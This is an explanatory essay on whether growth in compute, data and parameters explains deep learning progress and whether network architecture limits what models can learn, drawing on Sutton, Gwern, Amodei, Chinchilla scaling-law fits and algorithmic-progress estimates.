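# Scale as the main driver of deep learning progress, and whether architecture limits what systems can learn

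## What is being claimed, and by whom

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind current language models, image generators and speech recognisers. Its practitioners build a large formula and use an automatic procedure to adjust it until its outputs fit a set of examples. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast this "brain-inspired" approach with an older, logic-inspired one in which people design the symbols and the rules of inference by hand.

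Deep learning systems have improved enormously since about 2012, and researchers disagree about why. A common answer is that models, datasets and computing budgets grew, and that the design of the network mattered little as long as it wasn't a bad one. Some who give this answer also cite evidence from neuroscience, such as blind people who perceive shapes through touch or sound and brain tissue that seems to take over new work. The answer contains at least two claims, and the brain evidence bears only on the one about network design.

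### A network small enough to count

An example network predicts the next letter of an English text from the previous three, counting the space as a 27th letter. Each input letter becomes a row of 27 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere, so the network receives 81 numbers. These go to a middle layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The 27 output units compute similar sums from the 100 middle values, and a last step turns the results into probabilities, one for each possible next letter.

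The *architecture* is the fixed plan of which units connect to which and what operations they perform. The *parameters* are the weights and offsets. This network has 10,927 of them (81 × 100 + 100 in the middle layer, 100 × 27 + 27 in the output). They start as random numbers, and training sets them. The *training data* might be a million letters of text, roughly two novels. At each letter, a program computes the prediction error by comparing the network's probabilities with the letter that actually follows. The average of these errors is the *loss*. The program then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the error, and moves the parameter slightly that way.

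*Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each parameter takes about two operations per letter for the prediction and about four more for the correction. This gives the usual estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the pieces of text that a model trains on (here, single letters). The small network needs about 66 billion operations, which a laptop can easily do. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly five trillion times as many as the small network needs.

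The three-letter network can't use a name that appeared forty letters back, even when the choice between "he" and "she" depends on it. Adding units or training text won't fix this; only a different architecture will. A *recurrent network* processes the text one letter at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it can retain the name if the memory has room. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the classic example. A *transformer*, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most large language models since, uses a mechanism called attention to let each position draw directly on every earlier one in its window. For images, the classic design is the *convolutional network*, which applies the same small detector at every location in the picture.

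### Two claims that come apart

The *scale claim* is the historical claim that most progress in deep learning has come from more parameters, more data and more compute. The *architecture claim* is the counterfactual claim that the choice among reasonable architectures does not limit what a system can learn. People often assert both together, but neither implies the other.

Suppose every laboratory adopted the transformer in the same year and afterwards changed only the size of its models. All later gains would come from scale, so the scale claim would be true of that period. But if LSTMs of the same size would have stalled, the architecture claim would be false. When nobody varies a factor, the record contains almost no information about how much it matters.

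The architecture claim could also be true and the scale claim doubtful, if all decent architectures end up equally good and the gains came from better-chosen training text. Beren (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, comes close to this position. Scaling laws are the fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, and Beren thinks they are primarily a property of the dataset, given a "sufficiently universal" architecture. Beren also attributes the performance gains of the preceding two years mainly to datasets that matched the desired behaviour more closely, and only secondarily to more training on arbitrary web text. Beren gives no figures for this split and calls the whole picture "pretty uncertain", but the position is coherent, which is enough to show that the two claims are separate.

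### Sutton: general methods against built-in knowledge

The text that advocates of scale cite most is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. He argued that available computing power is roughly constant within one research project, so researchers make progress by building in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computing power becomes far cheaper, and methods that can make use of more of it overtake those that cannot.

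Sutton supports this with four histories. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though its programs also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed features such as edges and "generalized cylinders" in favour of networks that learn their own. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled until a method based on search or learning at larger scale did better. Sutton advises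 building in only the "meta-methods" by which a system can make its own discoveries.

Sutton's evidence is suggestive, since he chose the four histories himself and measures nothing. He argues against building in human knowledge of chess or phonetics and does not compare general-purpose networks with one another, so his target differs from the architecture claim. He also grants that modern vision networks still use some built-in architecture, namely convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". He has since come to doubt large language models, which many of his readers regard as the lesson's best confirmation.

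### Gwern: one simple architecture, made larger

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern wrote in 2020 in response to GPT-3, is much closer to both claims. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2 and nearly the same design, which Gwern called obsolete. Yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training, an ability that nobody had built in and that GPT-2 mostly lacked. Because the architecture hardly changed while the model and its training text grew, the comparison isolates the effect of growth better than most, but it cannot show how a rival architecture would have performed.

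Gwern explains such gains by a competition among the vast number of possible sub-models inside a large network. Those that memorise examples or rely on surface features are the quickest to learn, and they work well enough on a small dataset. For example, a table of remembered sums can take less room than a general procedure for addition. As the data become more varied, the table would have to keep growing, until the simplest sub-model that still predicts well is one that does arithmetic. On this account, size and data have to grow together, and a model that looks incapable of something may only be too small, or may have been trained on too little data to need that ability.

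Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, as in the brain, they can simply train larger and larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The "weak" alternative, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, also involves large models, but researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of the mind. Gwern briefly claims that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, and that transformers seem to be mostly about efficiency. The support for this is indirect. Several papers had shown mathematical connections between transformers and older designs, and Gwern took these to mean that the transformer's advantage is how well it trains on current hardware, rather than any new capability.

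In the essay, Gwern reported knowing of no one who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, or who could say what abilities the next model would have. Two years later, Gwern reported in a follow-up that scaling continued and "the curves have not bent".

### Amodei: seven factors

Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, set out his version in 2017 in a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he showed to only a few people. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds it and that it is basically the same as Sutton's lesson. Clever new techniques do not matter very much, in his view, and a few things do. He recalled listing seven:

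1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which must be broad.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective function that can go on scaling. This is the quantity that training improves, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, or reward for reaching a goal.
6. (and 7.) Normalisation or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the computation in a range where training stays stable.

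Only some of these factors concern size. Amodei illustrates the third factor with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on literary text, a narrow range of what people write, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of the internet. He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where companies began with mathematics competitions and then moved to wider sets of tasks, and where scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. Patel objected that reinforcement learning, unlike text prediction, has no public scaling law.

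Amodei had described the same document to Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, but with a different list. The earlier list includes the number of parameters and "symmetries", which bring architecture into the hypothesis. A convolutional network has the right symmetry for pictures because an object is the same object wherever it appears in the frame. An LSTM treats every moment in a sequence alike, which is also right, but it cannot attend over all of a long text. Amodei said recurrent networks "artificially close things off". He and Sutton do not quite agree here, since Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in.

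Amodei had still not published the document in 2023, so outsiders have only his recollections of it, and he said himself that the list could have had five items or nine. A more serious problem is that if the hypothesis covers data quality, the objective, numerical stability and the right symmetries, almost any successful invention can be described afterwards as removing an obstacle. Patel raised this with him in 2023, asking whether talk of scaling undersold the transformer, given that LSTMs would not have produced Claude 2. Amodei replied that he does think of such advances roughly as removing obstacles. That view is reasonable, but it leaves open how many obstacles remain and what it takes to find them.

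### Three readings of the architecture claim

These authors make different claims about architecture, which can be grouped into a weak, a middle and a strong reading. These labels differ from Gwern's "strong" and "weak", which concern whether one uniform method is enough.

On the weak reading, designers must first avoid bottlenecks and should then scale. The three-letter network fails the first requirement. Amodei's 2023 remarks fit this reading. He told Patel that a lack of "quite the right architecture" could be one reason for scaling laws to stop, though he thought it very unlikely that they would. He also said that the slope of improvement would be different with an LSTM. Architecture still matters a good deal on the weak reading, because nobody can be certain in advance that the current design has no bottlenecks.

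The middle reading holds that architecture changes the resources a network needs but not what it can eventually learn. Gwern, for example, remarks that recurrent networks would have reached the same point with more resources. Beren argues that natural data contain a few large regularities and an almost endless tail of finer ones, and that networks learn the large ones first. On this account, any sufficiently expressive network follows the same general curve, and the architecture helps set the coefficient, which determines how high the curve sits. Beren makes an exception for designs that cannot express core properties of the data, which may fall behind the curve altogether, and names LSTMs and plain fully connected networks as candidates.

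Under the middle reading, architecture can still limit systems in practice, depending on how much extra compute an inferior architecture needs. If it always needs ten times as much, a larger budget makes up the difference. If the multiple grows with scale, no budget is large enough to reach the shared end point. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote a well-known line from the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues: "Performance depends strongly on scale, weakly on model shape". Shape there means proportions such as depth and width within a transformer of given size. The line doesn't compare transformers with other architectures, so it doesn't support the middle reading.

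On the strong reading, architecture is irrelevant and the data alone determine what a trained model does. An OpenAI researcher, jbetker (2023), made this claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* after training many generative models. jbetker wrote that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. In jbetker's examples, which are image generators, large convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers, and methods that gradually refine an image out of noise produce the same images as methods that generate it piece by piece. This is a practitioner's impression, without measurements, and it depends on two large conditions, enough weights and enough training time. jbetker also grants that everything apart from the data is a means of delivering compute efficiently, which brings the claim close to the middle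 reading.

A team at MIT has proposed a research version of the convergence idea, the "Platonic representation hypothesis" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). It holds that very different models, given only streams of data, are arriving at a shared internal representation of the world. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, attributes the match between language models and vision models to both kinds of data coming from one world. Critics ask which representations to compare, since nobody can inspect a model's response to every possible sentence or image. Even a close match would not establish the strong reading, because two systems can represent the world alike and still differ in what they can do with it.

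### The argument from the brain

The remaining support for the architecture claim comes from neuroscience. In his lecture *Is there a path to AGI?*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng presents the evidence as a reason to hope that researchers may one day build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do whatever a typical person can. He cautions that artificial units are far simpler than neurons, and says he does not know whether the brain runs on one algorithm or a few. Jacob Cannell goes much further in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that Gwern cites in defining the strong scaling hypothesis. Amodei does not rely on the argument, and told Patel in 2023 that he had grown sceptical of biological analogies. The version that follows is pieced together from those who do use it.

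1. Brain tissue can take on the work of another sense, or of a region that the brain has lost. Ng and Cannell both cite animals in which experimenters redirected signals from the eye to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, after which that part responded to images. Ng reports the same for the cortex that processes touch. Both also cite devices that turn a camera picture into a pattern of voltages on the tongue, and people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. For lost regions the usual example is recovery after a stroke.

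2. So the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns by a general method rather than by circuits that evolution shaped for each task. Ng calls this the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, and Cannell traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. Cannell opposes it to the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, for whom the mind is a collection of specialised inborn programs. In Cannell's version only three things are innate: the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits.

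3. Artificial networks resemble the cortex in the relevant way. Cannell likens each patch of cortex to a general-purpose recurrent network with mostly local connections, and adds that many different learning algorithms reproduce the cortex's characteristic features when researchers run them on suitable sensory data. Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle* describes a result of 2014 that points the same way: Yamins and colleagues found that a network which had learned to identify objects in pictures matched activity in the brain's visual circuits substantially better than any other model of those circuits.

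Therefore architecture is not what limits artificial networks.

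## How loss falls as models, data and compute grow

The middle reading holds that networks of different designs follow one general curve as they grow. Researchers have measured that curve most closely for transformers that predict text. The best-known formula for it is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs:

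L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the losses of their runs.

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95, so a loss of that size means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

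Hoffmann and colleagues take E to be the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be sure, for example, which name follows "My sister is called". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, however good the training. B/D^b is the extra loss from finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and is updated a limited number of times. The coefficients A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the parameters reduces A/N^a by about 21%, whatever the model's original size.

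### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. Their paper gives rounded values, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered these more precise ones from comments in the original paper's source files.

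Seventy billion to the power 0.3392 is about 4,770, so the parameter term is 406.4 divided by 4,770, or 0.085. For the data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.2849 is about 2,890, which makes the data term 0.142. The table compares these results with those for a model with ten times the parameters and data.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
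| Floor | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Loss (from unrounded terms) | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Floor as a share of the loss | 88% | 94% |

The larger model needs a hundred times as much compute, because N and D are both ten times as large. The total loss falls by only 6%, but the reducible loss, which accounts for all the differences between models, falls by half, from 0.227 to 0.113. Both columns are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

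### Splitting a budget between size and data

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, so most of any new compute should go into size. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) differed widely in size, but all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

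Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained a range of model sizes at each. Loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point gave the best size for that budget. Third, they fitted the formula above and calculated the best split from it. The three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. By these estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger.

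In the formula, Gopher's size term is 0.053 and its data term is 0.221, so it had far more parameters than its training text could make use of. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.921, against Gopher's 1.967. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Model size and data weren't the only differences, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

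Both teams had trained transformers, so architecture doesn't explain why they disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, whatever their length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They first reproduced the older method on two datasets and got an exponent of about 0.85, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates). Then they corrected one thing at a time:

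- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the network's internal values into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest models this layer does most of the work. Including it lowered the exponent to about 0.70.
- Training began with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises from zero, and this lasted equally long for every model. For small models it took up most of the useful training time. A warm-up in proportion to model size brought the exponent to 0.60.
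- All models had used the same large batch, so small ones received only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size gave exponents of 0.52 and 0.50.

The last result did not require lowering the learning rate. When Porian and colleagues matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

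Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, the table that assigns each token its list of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song removed these parameters from the Chinchilla formula and applied it to the range of model sizes in the 2020 study. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They give less weight to optimiser settings than Porian and colleagues do, but both teams support increasing model size and data equally.

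This dispute shows why it is risky to compare architectures by their exponents. Competent researchers studying the same architecture got very different answers because they counted parameters differently and tuned their smallest models to different degrees. Parameter counting and tuning can easily differ between architectures too, and a study that overlooks this could mistake the effects of poor tuning for a scaling law.

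### A corrected fit and a higher floor

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to replicate the third of Hoffmann's methods, the fitted formula. They recovered 245 of the runs from a published scatter plot by converting each point's colour back into a loss, then excluded five outliers. The published constants fitted these runs badly. The reported uncertainty was also implausibly small, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

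The fitting program averaged the prediction errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

The correction strengthened the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the old constants imply a ratio of about 70, although Chinchilla was trained at 20 and the other two methods also pointed to about 20. The new constants agree with 20. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is best only for reaching a low loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

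The new constants also raise the floor, E, to 1.817. With them, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, of which 92% is floor, and the tenfold larger model's is 1.886, of which 96% is floor. Chinchilla's reducible loss is then 0.157, about 30% less than the earlier estimate of 0.227. The new constants are uncertain too. The standard error of E is 0.03, a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and B could easily be half or one and a half times its stated value.

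The Chinchilla formula adds a size term to a data term, as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that keeps Chinchilla-style exponents but links size and data as Kaplan and colleagues did. Its prediction errors are mostly lower than those of the Chinchilla form, sometimes by a wide margin. This is another reason to be cautious about any single fitted value for the loss floor.

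### Coefficient, exponent or floor

A better architecture could lower a scaling law's coefficient, raise its exponent or lower the loss floor. Which of these it changes matters to anyone whose compute budget is growing.

If developers always split their compute well between model size and data, the size and data terms combine into one, and the reducible loss falls as k/C^g, where C is compute and k is a coefficient. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent g is 1/6 for current language models and that architecture affects only the coefficients. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute.

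Suppose reducible loss is kC^(−g), where C is compute, and a new architecture lowers k by 20% but leaves g at 1/6. The old architecture would need (1/0.8)⁶ ≈ 3.8 times as much compute to match the new one. This multiple is the *compute-equivalent gain*, and here it is the same at every compute budget.

By the same arithmetic, a small percentage difference in total loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, which qualifies the finding of Kaplan and colleagues that a transformer's proportions hardly matter. In one of their comparisons, a very wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network. Most of the loss is irreducible, so at Chinchilla's scale a loss 3% higher would mean about 25% more reducible loss. That is the same gap as in the example above, and closing it would again take about 3.8 times as much compute. The models Kaplan and colleagues tested were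 much smaller than Chinchilla and had more reducible loss, so the real penalty was probably lower.

Now suppose that two architectures have the same reducible loss at some starting budget, and that from there the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.15 for one and 0.17 for the other. When compute for the one that improves faster has grown by a factor of x, the other needs its compute to grow by x^(0.17/0.15) to match the loss, which is x^0.133 times as much. This ratio is 2.5 after a thousandfold increase in compute, 6.3 after a millionfold increase and 16 after a billionfold one. It grows slowly but without limit, and it takes a 23,000-fold increase to reach the 3.8 of the previous example.

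The advantage of a better exponent can also be hidden at small scale. If the architecture with the better exponent starts with a reducible loss 20% higher than the other's, compute has to grow about 9,100-fold before their losses are equal. A laboratory that compared the two on small models would choose the wrong one for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as something that can change with scale, and reports evidence that it does when transformers replace LSTMs.

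Differences of 0.02 in the exponent g are hard to establish. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give g = 0.155 and those of Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.178, although both describe the same family of runs. These two estimates differ by more than the two architectures in the example do. Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent even more. Kaplan and colleagues fitted total loss with no floor term, and Pearce and Song report the compute exponent from that fit as 0.057, less than a third of the 0.178 estimated for reducible loss.

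A higher loss floor is the most serious handicap, and the three-letter network has one because of its short window. An architecture might learn almost everything a transformer can but have a floor 0.12 higher. With enough compute it could still match Chinchilla, whose reducible loss is above 0.12 on either set of constants, but it could never match the model with ten times the parameters and data, whose reducible loss is below 0.12 on both. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over it would rise towards infinity somewhere between those two models.

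The fitted value of E can't rule out such a handicap in transformers. If no standard transformer could learn some regularity in text, the resulting loss would remain at every size, and the fit would include it in E as if it were part of the unpredictability of language. The mistake would show only if another architecture reached a loss below that value. The architecture claim is therefore compatible with architectures having different coefficients, but different exponents would weaken it increasingly with scale, and different floors would refute it.

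### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, language models now usually go through reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving problems. Patel's objection to Amodei in February 2026, that this kind of training has no public scaling law, was only partly right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published a curve for it the previous October, though one that holds only for a given model and a given set of problems. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

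R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. With s = 2, about the value for the final recipe, a model has made 90% of its possible gain after using three times C_mid.

This curve shows whether a change raises the ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such changes, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different rule for turning rewards into parameter changes also raised it, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, although the longer limit slowed progress at first. A scheme that reduced processor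 idle time left the ceiling about where it was but reached it faster. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot of it.

The division between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that affect speed is less firm than these examples suggest. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe and then undid them one at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. In this recipe, for instance, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. Whether a change raises the ceiling seems to depend on which other weaknesses are present, as Amodei's talk of removing obstacles would suggest.

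None of these experiments isolates the effect of architecture. Khatri and colleagues did train a larger model with a different design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the two models also differed in size and earlier training.

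In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the ceiling is visible in runs that most researchers can afford. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and one with no ceiling, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the researchers continued training to almost twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

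A fitted ceiling is therefore trustworthy only if the run has gone far enough for its curve to start levelling off. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues describe other work from 2026, including Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training steps, and a study by Tan and colleagues of how model size, data and compute jointly affect mathematical reasoning.

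### Why loss does not reveal abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a model can gain an ability that affects very few of them while its loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the published plot only to within about 0.01, which is twenty times as large.

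Many tasks also require a model to get several steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a ten-step calculation succeeds about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore make a skill seem to appear suddenly. This is one possible explanation for why, as Gwern observed, nobody had predicted which abilities GPT-3 would have, even though loss falls smoothly with scale.

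Evidence suggests that a model that gets better at predicting web pages also gets better at predicting other text, such as books. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on the training data. Loss is less closely related to performance on particular skills. The formula implies that Chinchilla's loss was only about 2% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with Gopher's 29.5%, while both scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models produced toxic text about equally often.

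Equal loss isn't enough to show that two architectures learn the same things. One network might be slightly better at common phrases and the other at keeping track of who did what to whom, and their average losses could still agree to three decimal places. To compare what the networks have learned, researchers have to test these abilities separately.

Scores in reinforcement learning can mislead in a similar way, even though they measure success at a task directly. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on problems like the training ones kept rising. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models solved a problem at the first attempt and how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, models often did better at the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially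 in mathematics. The solutions suggest that training made the model more reliable where its preferred strategies worked but partly removed others, since the average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training improved both measures on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost never solved at the first attempt. First-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

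## How much of the progress came from scale

Researchers test the scale claim by estimating how much of the improvement since about 2012 came from using more compute and how much from better methods. To compare the two, they express each new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If reaching a given loss used to take 10²¹ operations and takes 10²⁰ with the new method, the gain is tenfold.

### Dividing the credit

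Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 100 times the compute of its old one, using methods that need only a tenth as much compute for the same performance. The new model does as well as the old methods would have done with 1,000 times the old model's compute. Researchers call this a thousandfold growth in *effective compute*. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually compare them by their logarithms. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps and a factor of 10 is one, so compute accounts for two-thirds of the growth on this scale.

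Dividing up the fall in loss is harder, because each factor's contribution depends on which one comes first. If a reducible loss of 1 falls with the one-sixth power of compute, adding the compute first lowers it to 0.46, and the better methods then lower it to 0.32. If the methods come first, they lower it to 0.68, and the compute then lowers it to 0.32. The methods therefore account for 0.15 of the fall if they come second and 0.32 if they come first. A common solution is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. Here it attributes 66% of the fall to compute and 34% to methods.

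### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of English text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to this data in which each parameter and training token counts for more the later the model appeared. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

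At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. The compute used for leading models grew about a million-fold over the same years, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same estimate but date it to 2012–2023 and say compute grew ten-million-fold, which would raise the share to 62%.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to explain the differences between particular models. Larger models and datasets explain 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 81% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 95% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. Overall, scale explains about 60–95% of the improvement, and its share rises over time. The transformer accounts for about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in the period, with a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, though the interval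 runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

These results support the scale claim, but the method has weaknesses that Ho and colleagues partly acknowledge. They did not observe a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data. Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the estimate, adds that the estimate relies on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

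The formula also gives an improvement the same multiplier at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to test that assumption.

### Undoing the improvements one by one

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains from the modern components were modest.

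- *Normalisation* before each block of the network, instead of after it, gave a gain of 1.87.
- *The optimiser* AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent.
- *Rotary position encoding*, a newer way to tell the network where each token stands, gave 1.44.
- *SwiGLU*, a newer version of the function that each unit applies to its sum, gave 1.17.
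- *The learning-rate schedule* made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying the efficiency gains from individual changes overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build a "Retro" transformer, the product of the individual gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

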